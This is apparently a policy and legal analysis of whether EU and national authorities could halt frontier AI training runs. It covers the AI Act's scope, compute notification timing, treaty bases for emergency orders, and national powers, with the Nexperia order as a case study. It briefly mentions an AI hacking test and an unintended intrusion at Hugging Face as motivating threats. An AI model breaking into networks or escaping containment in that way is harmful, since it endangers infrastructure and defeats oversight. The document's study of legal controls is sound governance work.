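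Ireland's case against X concerned the training of Grok, for which X began using its European users' public posts on 7 May 2024. The Irish Data Protection Commission was X's lead regulator because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. The commission spent the following months in talks with X, then made an urgent application to the High Court in early August under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018. That section allows the court to suspend, restrict or prohibit data processing when people's rights need immediate protection. The commission had never applied under it before.

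The court did not have to rule because X undertook on 8 August, within days of the application, to stop using the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. X made the undertaking permanent on 4 September, and the case ended. The threat of a court order worked quickly, but by then X had been able to train on the data for almost three months. The commission opened a formal inquiry into the training in April 2025.

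Regulators' response to sexual deepfakes has been more cautious. In a July 2026 report, the Garante (2026) described its investigation into tools that imitate people's voices and images. The investigation ended with the Garante warning users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff, an app that "undresses" people in photographs, that what they were doing might be illegal. A warning does not stop a service from running. The Garante had gone further against Clothoff's operator in October 2025 by barring it from processing Italian users' data.

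### What the orders left running

All of these orders were limited to a national market or a set of personal data. While ChatGPT was offline in Italy, OpenAI kept serving the rest of Europe and could keep developing its models in the United States. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the Italian order, so anyone could run it on their own machines without sending data to China. The order did not cover those copies, and DeepSeek released an improved version of R1 that May. X's undertaking removed some of the data available for training Grok, but training could continue on other data, and Grok-2 came out five days later.

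Data protection law could in principle go further. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, advised that if a developer had trained a model on unlawfully processed data, an authority could order it to erase the dataset or even the model. That would be closer to a true halt than anything in Article 79, because the order could cover the saved weights. An authority would still need to show that the developer had misused personal data and that erasure was proportionate. If a model were dangerous because it could break into computer networks, these requirements would have little to do with the danger. A foreign developer could also refuse to delete weights held abroad.

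## Why the EU AI Act barely reaches models still in training

With few exceptions, the AI Act's duties begin when a company supplies a model or system in the EU. A developer could therefore train a frontier model for months, even in a European data centre, without any authority having clear grounds under the Act to stop the run.

### The events that trigger the Act

Under Article 2, the Act applies to a company that places an AI system on the market or puts one into service. For general-purpose models, the article lists only placing on the market.

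The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "placing on the market" as making a system or model available in the EU for the first time. This means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of business, whether or not the company charges for it. "Putting into service" applies only to systems and means supplying one to its first user or for the company's "own use in the Union". Renting chips, collecting data and running a training job fit neither definition.

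Under the Act, a company becomes the provider of a model by developing it and placing it on the market. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models apply to providers, so a company that has only trained a model can argue that it is not yet a provider.

### What the Act excludes

Several provisions narrow the Act's scope further. This year's Digital Omnibus amended other parts of Articles 2 and 3 but left all of these provisions unchanged.

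| Provision | What it excludes | Limits of the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(3) | Systems that are only for military, defence or national security purposes | Does not cover a system that also has civilian uses |
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models built and put into service only for scientific research and development | Does not cover a model with any other purpose |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service | Does not cover testing in real-world conditions; other EU law still applies |
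| Article 3(63) | Models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market | Ends when the company places the model on the market |
| Recital 97 | A company's own model used for purely internal processes | Only if the processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights |

Article 2(3) also leaves national security to the member states, as the EU treaties do. A company that sells the same model to the public and to an army remains subject to the Act. If a government built a frontier model purely for defence, the Commission would almost certainly have no power over it.

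The exclusion in Article 2(8) is the biggest obstacle to a halt order, because it could cover the whole period before anyone uses the model. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that its exact extent is unclear. Development usually runs from planning and small experiments through the main training run to fine-tuning, and the exclusion might cover all of these steps or only some.

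The exception for real-world testing covers only temporary tests of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI did not intend its models to reach the open internet during the July hacking test, so Article 2(8) probably still exempted the test.

Recital 97 is part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which courts can use to interpret the articles but not to override them. The recital's exclusion for internal use is also in tension with its statement that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

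### Duties that begin before release

The clearest early duty is to notify the Commission of a very large training run. *Article 52* requires a provider to do this within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk, "or it becomes known that it will be met". In practice, a model meets the condition when its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations.

Companies reserve chips well in advance, so they can usually predict whether a run will pass the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore tell them to estimate the total training compute before the main run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. The notice should give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. The guidelines do not require it to include where the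 chips are or when the run will end.

Under the same guidelines, a model's life starts with its "large pre-training run", the main run that gives it its general abilities. From then on, the provider should continuously assess and reduce systemic risks. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them.

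The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, acknowledges that duties applying before a model is placed on the market are hard to reconcile with Article 2(8). The Commission answers that some duties by their nature concern development. Article 55, for example, requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. However, the Commission describes these as duties for models "intended for, but prior to, the placing on the market". A company that does not plan to sell its model in the EU, or says it has not decided, could argue that it need not notify anyone.

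The Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook on how to meet the Act's duties, goes further. Companies that sign it promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, and to "only proceed with the development", sale or use of the model if they find those risks acceptable. Under reporting rules that Pistillo also quotes, a signatory must tell the Commission how it has used the model to develop or test other models, and outline the techniques it plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months.

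A signatory that kept this promise would have to stop a training run when the risks became unacceptable. But the company makes that judgement itself, and the Digital Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". The Commission could not enforce the promise as an order, though it could use a broken promise as evidence that the company had neglected its duties under Article 55.

### How far a run gets before the notice is due

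Suppose a developer trains one model on 100,000 chips without interruption, and each chip performs an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That is 40% of the output of a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵, which allows for the time chips spend waiting for data. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so the time needed to reach the threshold is:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 250,000 seconds, or about 69 hours

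If the company made its estimate on the day the run began, its notice would be due on day 14, eleven days after the run passed the threshold. If it somehow learned of this only when the run passed the threshold, the notice would be due on day 17. The next table varies the number of chips but not their speed, and assumes the company makes its estimate on the first day.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Operations completed by day 14 |
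|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 20,000 | 14.5 days | 0.97 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 | 28.9 days | 0.48 × 10²⁵ |

With fewer than about 20,700 chips, the notice is due before the run crosses the threshold. With more, it may come afterwards.

The delay matters less than these figures suggest, because 10²⁵ operations is a small part of a very large run. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 145 days on the same 100,000 chips, so even a notice on day 14 would reach the Commission in the first tenth of the run. A company that finished its plans a month ahead should give notice before training starts. The Commission would then have months to act, if it had a suitable power.

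### Whether the Commission could order a pause

Article 52 does not give the Commission power to halt training. If a company fails to notify it, the Commission can still classify the model as a systemic-risk model and fine the company. If the company disputes the classification, its duties continue during the dispute, but they do not require it to stop training.

Article 93's market measures cannot stop the training of a model that has no customers. The European Commission's power to request "mitigation measures" is a more promising way to stop training, because the article does not define them. The Commission could argue that a pause in training reduces risk, that Article 55 expressly covers risks from development, and that the lifecycle of a model in training has already begun.

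The developer would reply that the Act does not apply to development before release, and that non-binding guidelines cannot change this. It could add that it is not yet a provider. The developer has the better argument if nobody has supplied the model. A court would be reluctant to approve a fine for breaking a duty that the Act does not clearly impose.

The Commission has a better case when a model is already on sale and the company is still training it. Under the guidelines, anything the company later develops from the same pre-training run counts as the same model. An unreleased, improved version may therefore be part of a model that is already on the EU market. If an evaluation raised serious concern about the released version, the Commission could plausibly request a pause in the model's further training. The request could cover months of reinforcement learning, although a company could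 avoid it by starting a new model from scratch.

Otherwise the Commission has to rely on persuasion. The AI Office expects to begin talking to companies early in a model's development, and it could warn a company that it would seek restrictions as soon as the model went on sale. That might lead a company that wanted European customers to slow down or add safeguards, but a company that planned to keep the model for itself would have little reason to do so.

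### The dispute over internal deployment

Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. If a company's own use counts as supply, the Act could apply from the first day of that use.

The main argument for this reading starts from the definition of putting into service, which includes a company's own use in the EU. A developer that gives staff in Dublin an internal coding assistant arguably puts an AI system into service. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Useful internal work usually requires such a system, because the model needs tools, computing resources and permission to use them.

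Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would perversely apply to internal systems built on narrow, weaker models but not to those built on the most capable ones.

A shorter argument treats internal business use as itself a form of placing on the market. Another EU regulation defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. Pistillo concedes that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and would remove most of the difference between the two triggering events.

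Opponents can point to the wording of Article 2, which uses "putting into service" for systems but not for models. The omission looks deliberate. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before release. Lawmakers can regulate internal use explicitly, as California did in SB 53, which expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The AI Act has no similar clause.

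The argument from Recital 97 is also open to challenge. Pistillo rejects a broad research exemption based on a different recital because recitals cannot depart from the articles. A developer could use the same rule to argue that Recital 97 cannot make internal use of a model count as a sale.

The Commission leans towards the broader reading. Its guidelines count a model as placed on the market if, for example, it is used for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. In its questions and answers, the Commission goes further and treats the exclusion for purely internal use as unavailable to models with systemic risk. On that view, any internal system that a company puts into service in the EU brings its frontier model under the Act. The EU courts have not yet settled the question.

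Even on the broad reading, a company might claim the exemption for scientific research, especially if it uses the model to study or build other AI models. The Act does not define scientific research but distinguishes it from research aimed at products. Pistillo borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which gives special treatment to small-scale experiments under controlled conditions. Training a small model to study deception would pass that test, while using a model to improve the company's training methods would probably not.

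The comparison is imperfect because some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data-protection law defines scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work. A basic discovery can also end up in the next commercial model. However, most frontier models would fail the exemption's simpler requirement that scientific research be their only purpose. A company cannot meet this requirement if it also uses its best model for ordinary programming or legal work.

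### A model never sold in the EU

The table shows how both readings apply to a systemic-risk model that its developer keeps for itself. On the narrow reading, a company's own use never counts as placing a model on the market.

| Situation | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model is still in training, even on rented chips in Ireland | Not covered | Not covered |
| Only staff in the United States use the model and its output | Not covered | Not covered |
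| Staff in the United States use it and send its output to colleagues in the EU | System covered, model doubtful | Model not covered |
| Staff in Dublin or Paris use it directly | Covered | Model not covered |

The third row depends on another part of Article 2, which applies the Act to foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. Code or research results sent to a European office could count as output. But that rule concerns systems, and the claim that the company has also placed the underlying model on the EU market is harder to support.

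Even in the case in the last row, winning the argument would give the Commission only limited control over an American developer. A withdrawal would stop staff in Dublin and Paris from using the model, but not their colleagues in California. The company could also avoid the dispute by cutting off its European offices' access to the model. The Commission would benefit more from the information it gained, because a covered developer would have to assess the model's risks and report serious incidents.

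A withdrawal would have a greater effect on a developer based in the EU, such as Mistral. If most of its staff work in Paris, the withdrawal could take an internal model almost entirely out of use. The developer could still start training a successor the next day, because the Act would not apply to the new model until somebody put it to use.

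## What the EU may not do, and what member states can do in an emergency

The AI Act largely does not apply to a developer that trains a dangerous model in Paris or Dublin but has not yet supplied it to anyone. Whether any other law could stop the developer depends on how the EU treaties divide power between the EU and the member states.

Under the principle of conferral in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU has only the powers, called competences, that its member states have given it. Every EU law must rest on a particular treaty article, known as its legal basis, and the Court of Justice can annul a law that rests on the wrong one. Article 4(2) of the treaty says that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The Commission therefore cannot halt a frontier AI project simply because it threatens national security, and needs a legal basis whose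 purpose fits the order.

Member states do not escape EU law just by invoking national security. *Bukla (C-26/25)* (Matevžič, 2026) recounts that in *ZZ*, a 2013 case about the free movement of EU citizens, the Court of Justice held that a state may limit a person's right to an effective remedy only as far as strictly necessary. In *Bukla*, Hungary had been deciding immigration cases based on classified security opinions that neither the foreigner nor the immigration authority could read. A company that received an unexplained halt order could make a similar complaint if the order affected its rights under EU law.

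### Four possible bases for an EU halt

The EU has four plausible legal routes to an emergency order. In the table, a qualified majority means at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population.

| Legal route | Purpose | Who decides | Fastest notable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 114 | Harmonising national laws so that the internal market works | Parliament, and the Council by qualified majority | 20 days, to postpone medical-device rules in April 2020 |
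| Article 122 | Responding to severe economic difficulties, especially shortages | Council by qualified majority, without Parliament | 9 days, to freeze Russian assets in December 2025 |
| Article 215 | Foreign-policy sanctions | Council, after a unanimous foreign-policy decision | 1 day, after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 |
| Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | Keeping goods, services and workers moving in a crisis | Council by qualified majority, then the Commission | No known use |

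The times for Articles 114 and 122 are counted from the Commission's proposal. The time for Article 215 is counted from the invasion, and it understates how long the procedure took because officials had already been preparing the sanctions for weeks.

**Article 114**, the main basis of the AI Act, authorises legislation, so it is better suited to creating a standing power in advance than to issuing an order in an emergency. The Court of Justice accepted in 1994 that an internal-market law can let the Commission act against particular products. Legislators could therefore probably give the Commission a power to stop training runs, if they showed convincingly that differing national rules would otherwise divide the market. In 2000 the Court annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because much of it did nothing to remove obstacles to trade, and a developer would make the same argument against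 a law aimed purely at dangerous research. Such a law could also take much longer than the 20 days needed to postpone the medical-device rules in 2020, since few people objected to that change, whereas the AI Act took more than three years.

**Article 122** is faster. It lets the Council adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation", and the Council has used it repeatedly since 2022, mostly for energy. A measure adopted in December 2025 shows that the Council can also use it to prohibit private companies from doing something. The EU had frozen the Russian central bank's assets in 2022 through sanctions that all 27 states had to renew every six months, so Hungary could threaten to release the money by refusing to renew them. The Commission proposed a replacement under Article 122 on 3 December, ambassadors agreed to it on 11 December, and the Council adopted it the next day. Euronews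 (2025) reported that it bars the institutions holding the assets from transferring any of the €210 billion back to Russia. According to LaPresse's *Ukraine EU countries give green light to indefinite freeze on Russian assets* (2025), 25 states voted for it and two against.

The Council voted in writing, without a meeting. Every state must agree to use this procedure, including those that intend to vote no (Kreilinger 2025, *Article 122 TFEU*). A government determined to protect its own AI company could refuse, which would delay a halt but not prevent it.

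If a model had already disabled banks or power grids, the Council could plausibly describe a ban on running it as an economic measure under Article 122. Halting a training run before any damage would be harder to defend. Leichsenring and Popp argue in Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) that courts look at a measure's predominant purpose, and that the asset freeze is a sanction presented as economic policy. A developer could likewise argue that the predominant purpose of a halt was public safety. It could add that Article 122 applies "without prejudice" to other treaty procedures, and that the EU already regulates AI under Article 114. One reader replied to the article that the Court has never settled how far economic powers may serve foreign-policy aims, and Leichsenring and Popp accept that it has not ruled directly on Article 122.

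The Court could clarify Article 122 in a case about SAFE, an EU loan scheme for buying weapons. The European Parliament sued in August 2025 because the Council had used the article to exclude it from the decision, and Eunews (2026) reported in May that the case was still pending. Chieze, in *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE*, expects the Court to uphold the scheme, and lists urgency, exceptionality, temporariness and solidarity between states as the conditions for using the article. A halt of a few months would more easily count as temporary than the indefinite asset freeze. Even a legally doubtful halt might last long enough to be useful, since the Council can adopt one in days and the Court usually takes more than a year to rule.

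**Article 215** covers sanctions, which can stop a company's activity outright, as when the EU banned broadcasts by the Russian state outlet RT in March 2022. The EU also has a standing sanctions regime for cyber-attacks from abroad. If the Council listed a foreign developer under it, nobody in the EU could make funds or economic resources available to that developer, which would probably include rented computing. Losing that computing would end a training run in case 2, where a foreign developer uses a European data centre. But the regime targets those responsible for serious attacks or attempted attacks, and an unintended intrusion like the one at Hugging Face fits it badly. All 27 governments would also have to agree to the listing, quite possibly of an American company and over Washington's objections. Sanctions are the wrong instrument for a European developer working in Europe, because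 there is no foreign threat to respond to.

The emergency measures in the European Union's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024) do not let the Commission order a company to stop developing AI. Legislators wrote the act to keep supplies moving, after governments closed borders and competed for masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, though its recitals also mention large cyber-attacks as a possible crisis. Once the Council has activated emergency mode, for up to six months at a time, the Commission can ask companies to prioritise certain orders. A company may refuse, but if it accepts and then breaks its commitment, it faces a fine of at most €100,000. The Commission originally wanted the power to instruct companies without their consent, but legislators removed it, according to *How resilient will the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be?* in the Common Market Law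 Review. The act also excludes semiconductors and electricity, the two things a training run needs most.

### France

France has the widest emergency powers of the states considered here, and it used them against a technology company in 2024. On 13 May riots broke out in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, and several people died in the following two days. On 14 May the prime minister decided to block TikTok there because users were spreading calls to violence. The territory's telecoms office helped apply the block the next day.

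The government declared a state of emergency on 15 May under a 1955 law. Ministers can do this by decree when serious disorder creates an imminent danger, or when events amount to a public disaster. The state of emergency lasts twelve days unless parliament extends it. The law allows measures such as curfews, house arrest and searches, and it lets the interior minister block online services that incite or glorify terrorism. That last power did not apply to TikTok and would not apply to a training run.

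The prime minister relied instead on "exceptional circumstances", a doctrine that French courts developed during the First World War. The Conseil d'État (2025), France's highest administrative court, confirmed that in a grave emergency the authorities may take any indispensable measure when existing law gives them no way to act. A complete block of an online service is also lawful only if no milder technical measure is immediately available, and only for as long as the authorities need to find one. The prime minister had set no end date and had tied the block only to the continuing unrest, so the court annulled it on 1 April 2025.

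By then the block had been over for ten months. In May 2024 the court's urgent-applications judge had refused to suspend it because the applicants had not shown that it caused them immediate and concrete harm, according to the Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia*. The government ended the block on 29 May, two weeks after it began. An AI developer could prove immediate harm more easily than the campaign groups and individuals who sued over TikTok, since idle chips cost money every hour.

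This doctrine is the closest thing in the EU to a general halt power. It can support an order to stop without any statute about AI, and in 2024 an order under it took effect a day after the decision. A pause in training would also interfere less with free expression than blocking a social network. But the government would have more trouble proving an emergency. The court accepted the emergency in New Caledonia because people were dying, whereas officials trying to stop a training run might have only test results and a forecast. Verfassungsblog's *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (2025) warns that the ruling could vastly expand the executive's emergency powers. Broader powers would make it easier to stop a frontier project, but a government could also use them against other companies.

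Article 16 of the French constitution goes further. It lets the president take whatever measures the circumstances require, after consulting the prime minister, the heads of both houses of parliament and the Constitutional Council. These measures could include ordering a company to stop any activity. But the president can use Article 16 only if there is a grave and immediate threat to the country's institutions, independence, territory or international commitments, and the constitutional authorities cannot function normally. Charles de Gaulle is the only president to have used it, after generals seized Algiers in April 1961. By the time an AI model caused a crisis that met both conditions, a halt order might come too late.

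IRIS (2024), a French research institute, explains that requisitions for the general needs of the nation under France's Defence Code were designed to secure services for the country's essential activities. Since a 2023 reform, ministers can requisition any company, goods or services needed to counter an actual or foreseeable threat to those activities or to the population. The government could use this power to take over a data centre and leave the chips idle, arguing that it needed control of the machines to counter the threat. That would stretch a law meant for obtaining goods and services, but its wording leaves room for the argument.

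Prefects, who represent the state in each French department, have a more flexible power. In an emergency that their ordinary police powers cannot handle, they can requisition goods and services and order "any useful measure" until the threat to public order has ended. In October 2022 prefects used this power to make striking workers keep fuel depots running, but its wording could also cover an order to switch off machines. A prefect can sign such an order without a meeting of ministers.

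France may now have another emergency power. The bill that became its military programming law in August 2026 created a "national security alert", which ministers would declare by decree. As drafted in April, the alert required a "serious and current threat" to national security, according to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. *Amendement N° DN138* (Récalde, Pic and colleagues, 2026) would have required the government to inform parliament within three days and hold a debate, but it failed. The alert would let authorities depart from existing rules, which would speed up their own work but would not in itself let them stop a private company.

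### Germany

Germany's economic security laws date from the Cold War. The main one lets the federal government regulate how companies produce, deliver and use goods and services so that the army and civilians have what they need. The government could in theory forbid one use of computing to free chips for another. But it may use these powers only to secure supplies for defence, and normally only after parliament has declared a state of tension, a formal step before a state of defence, or has specifically approved their use.

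Ministers acted much faster against two Russian energy companies in 2022. On 1 April Gazprom announced that it had given up Gazprom Germania, a Berlin company that owned gas traders and large storage sites. An obscure Russian buyer had ordered the company's liquidation, although Germany had not approved the purchase. On Monday 4 April the economy minister, Robert Habeck, made the Federal Network Agency the company's trustee. The agency took over the shareholders' voting rights and could dismiss managers or give them instructions. In June the government extended the trusteeship under the Energy Security Act, which parliament had strengthened in May, and supported the company with a loan of roughly €10 billion. In November it nationalised the business, by then called SEFE.

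On 16 September 2022 the government put two German subsidiaries of Rosneft, the Russian oil company, under the same agency's trusteeship. The subsidiaries owned shares in three refineries and accounted for about 12% of Germany's refining capacity. Banks and suppliers had become reluctant to deal with them, and ministers feared that the refineries would stop. Rosneft sued, but the Federal Administrative Court upheld the trusteeship in March 2023. Rosneft kept its formal ownership. The government renewed the trusteeship every six months, and by September 2025 had extended it to March 2026.

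Such a trustee would be very useful in an AI emergency because it could instruct managers to stop a run, find out where the weights were and prevent staff from moving them. But the Energy Security Act allows trusteeship only for companies that run critical energy infrastructure, and only when the security of supply is in danger. In both cases the government intervened to keep a business going. The Dutch law used against the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025 also aims to protect supply. Germany would need a new law to appoint a trustee for an AI developer on safety grounds.

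The first Gazprom order rested on another statute, the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which fits case 2 better. Under section 6, the economy ministry can prohibit a particular transaction with a foreign party, or order a company to take a particular step, if this averts a danger to essential security interests or public safety. The ministry could bar a data centre in Frankfurt from renting chips to a foreign developer. Such an order lapses after six months unless the government turns it into a regulation. Section 6 does not cover a German developer that trains on its own machines without any foreign transaction.

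For that developer, the best available power is probably the police law of the state where it is based. These laws contain general clauses that let authorities take necessary measures against a concrete danger, meaning harm that is sufficiently likely in the particular case. Those measures can include an order to stop. Local officials would have to explain to a court why a training run met that standard.

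### Ireland and Italy

Ireland has the European headquarters of many American technology companies, and data centres used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024. But its government has no general statute that lets it stop a company on national security grounds. The constitution allows exceptional emergency legislation only in time of war or armed rebellion. An investment-screening law, in force since January 2025, lets a minister block certain foreign deals or attach conditions to them, but it applies only when there is a transaction. The grid operator can make large users cut their demand, but only when electricity is scarce, and many data centres have their own generators. The most practical existing route is a High Court application like the one that led X to stop using Europeans' posts to train Grok, but this is available only where personal data is at stake.

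But Ireland can legislate very quickly. On the night of 6 February 2013, the government introduced a bill to liquidate Irish Bank Resolution Corporation, the successor to the failed Anglo Irish Bank. By the next morning, both houses had passed it and the president had signed it. The state owned that bank, so there was no hostile shareholder to overcome, and a law aimed at an American company would meet more political and constitutional resistance. Still, a government with a majority and a draft ready could create a halt power within a day or two.

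Italy's "golden power" is mainly a form of investment screening, but it also lets the government issue some orders when a company's ownership is not changing. The government can veto certain company resolutions, such as one to move strategic technology abroad, and it can block purchases of equipment for 5G mobile networks. In October 2020 it stopped the telecoms company Fastweb from buying 5G equipment from Huawei. A ministerial decree can extend the 5G rules to cloud technology. These powers could stop an Italian developer from transferring its model weights to a foreign partner. However, they apply only to a planned resolution or purchase, so they do not cover a training run already under way.

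### How EU law limits a national halt

Even if national law lets a government halt AI development, EU law may prevent it from doing so. The first recital of the AI Act says the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it expressly allows this. A developer would cite that recital against a national halt on ordinary safety grounds. The government could answer that recitals are not binding, and that the Act cannot prevent national restrictions on activities its own articles exclude, such as research before release. The government's position is stronger if it acts for national security, which the Act leaves to member states.

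Free-movement law protects companies established in one EU country that do business in another. It would matter if France stopped an Irish subsidiary from renting computers near Paris, but much less if France stopped Mistral from training there, because a French company working in France is a largely domestic matter. An American parent company has fewer free-movement rights of its own, though its investments have some protection.

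The treaties allow member states to impose restrictions for public security, but the Court of Justice requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and a proportionate response. In 2023 it ruled that Hungary could not block a foreign-owned company's purchase of a quarry merely to secure local supplies of gravel, sand and clay. A government would have a far stronger case for restricting an AI model that can break into hospitals or power grids. Before restricting an online service based in another EU country, a government must normally ask that country to act and notify the Commission. In an emergency it can act at once and notify both afterwards.

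Two treaty articles give member states more freedom to act. One of them, Article 346, lets a state protect essential security interests connected with the production of or trade in arms. This could cover a model built for weapons, but probably not a general-purpose model with civilian customers. The article also lets a state withhold information whose disclosure would harm those interests, which may help it keep evidence about a model's capabilities secret.

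Article 347 covers war, serious international tension that threatens war, and internal disturbances serious enough to affect law and order. Member states must consult each other about the effects of their measures on the internal market. Greece relied on the article in February 1994 when it imposed a trade embargo on the newly independent Republic of Macedonia. The Commission sued, but the Court of Justice refused to suspend the embargo, and Greece lifted it in October 1995 before the Court gave judgment. A government that halted a training run during riots or a threatened war could hope that the Court would likewise leave the halt in place while the case was pending. A dangerous result in a laboratory test would not by itself meet the article's conditions.

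## The Dutch order against Nexperia

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government froze the assets of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, under a Cold War supply law from 1952 that no minister had used before. The order did not need a parliamentary vote or court approval, and it came twelve days after the first warning. China retaliated four days later, and by late 2026 the company had in effect split in two.

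### The Goods Availability Act

The Dutch parliament passed the Goods Availability Act (Wet beschikbaarheid goederen) to keep supplies available in a war or similar crisis. The original text, published in the Staatsblad as *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), applied to all property, whether movable or immovable, tangible or intangible. The current version uses the Civil Code's definition of goods, which covers physical objects and property rights such as patents and contractual claims.

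Any minister may issue an order if they consider it necessary to keep goods available "in preparation for emergencies", though ministers of other departments need the economic affairs minister's agreement. In reply to questions from Verouden, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*), Vincent Karremans, the economic affairs minister at the time, wrote that an emergency only has to be conceivable, and that a serious threat to the country's economic security can count as one.

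The order binds whoever owns, possesses or uses the goods. It can forbid them to alter the goods, move them or use them differently without written permission, and it can require specific changes. It can also forbid them to consume or process the goods, or require maintenance. It can require them to comply at a place outside the Netherlands.

The Act's enforcement clauses, as enacted in 1952, also let inspectors enter business premises with police help. If a company disobeys, the minister can have the work done or undone at its expense, and the company's staff must assist. Deliberate disobedience carried up to two years in prison. The European Commission has no comparable power to carry out a measure itself against a general-purpose AI model.

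The state must compensate anyone who suffers damage because of an order. If the two sides cannot agree on a sum, a government-appointed commission makes the final decision. The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) confirmed that a company can also contest the order. Under general Dutch administrative law, an objection does not normally suspend an order, but a judge can suspend it in urgent cases.

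### From the first warning to the order

Nexperia, once part of Philips, makes simple chips that carmakers and electronics companies buy in huge quantities. The Chinese company Wingtech took control in 2019, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive. Foreign governments had worried about this ownership for years, and Britain had forced Nexperia to sell a chip plant in Newport, Wales. Nexperia had been discussing possible safeguards with the Dutch economic affairs ministry since late 2023.

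On 18 September 2025 the ministry received the first reports that Nexperia was improperly moving money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang controlled. Karremans (2025) told parliament in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* that Wingtech had supported the transfers. There were also advanced plans to close or greatly shrink the European factories and research sites once enough had been moved. The minister decided in principle to intervene on 25 September, consulted the prime minister and several other members of the government, and issued the order on 30 September.

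The Dutch ministry took seven days to reach a decision and another five to turn it into an order. When the US government acted against Anthropic in June 2026, it took less than a day to decide and a little over four hours to turn the decision into an order. The Dutch ministry had the advantage of already knowing Nexperia well after almost two years of talks.

The minister did not announce the order. The Act requires publication only when an order is general, and the minister can deliver an individual order to the company. Karremans later argued that telling more people would have made the transfers more likely to go ahead. The ministry informed Britain and Germany the same day, because Nexperia had factories there, and told the United States and China almost immediately. The public found out on 12 October, after Wingtech disclosed the order, and the minister wrote to parliament two days later.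 All this happened during an election campaign, under a caretaker government.

### What the minister did and what the court did

The order barred Nexperia and 30 subsidiaries, branches and offices around the world from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or personnel for a year, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order*. The minister could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company, its future in Europe or the supply of chips. Normal production and exports had to continue, according to the minister's answers in Oualhadj and Karremans (2025), *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*. Because the order kept the factories running and stopped managers from moving them, it was in that respect close to the opposite of a halt order.

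On 1 October, some of Nexperia's directors applied to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that deals with company mismanagement. The chamber provisionally suspended Zhang, the chief executive, within a day. After a hearing the following week, it extended the suspension for the length of the proceedings and took two further measures to separate Wingtech from the running of the company. The minister did not dismiss Zhang or take over any shares, although many reports described the order as a seizure.

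| | Minister's order | Enterprise Chamber's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Goods Availability Act | Company law |
| Who started it | Economic affairs minister | Some of Nexperia's directors |
| Interest protected | Chip supply in the Netherlands and Europe | The company |
| Effect | Froze assets, intellectual property, business and staffing | Suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a decisive vote, put all but one of the shares under independent management |
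| Duration | Suspended after 50 days | Wingtech still without control in November 2026 |

The Dutch state joined the court proceedings and supported the directors' request, although the Government of the Netherlands called the case "completely separate" from the order and the court decided independently. The state had a practical reason to support the request because the minister needed managers who would cooperate. The order could affect factories abroad only through the Dutch head office's control over its subsidiaries. Karremans (2025) later offered members of parliament a confidential look at the state's letter to the court, parts of which had already leaked.

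### China's export controls and the suspension

On 4 October Chinese officials told the Dutch government that an export control aimed at Nexperia would take effect that day. Nexperia made many of its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, in Europe and sent them to Asia for cutting, packaging and testing. Its plant in Dongguan, in southern China, had handled about 70% of its shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico. In late October the Dutch head office worsened the split by suspending wafer deliveries to Dongguan in a dispute over payment.

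The minister had expected the order to be sensitive in China. The ministry tried to limit the reaction, evidently without success, by informing Beijing quickly and explaining that the measure concerned the chief executive's conduct, not China. The first sign of relief came from a trade deal between the United States and China, which the White House described on 1 November. As part of the deal, China committed to let chip shipments resume.

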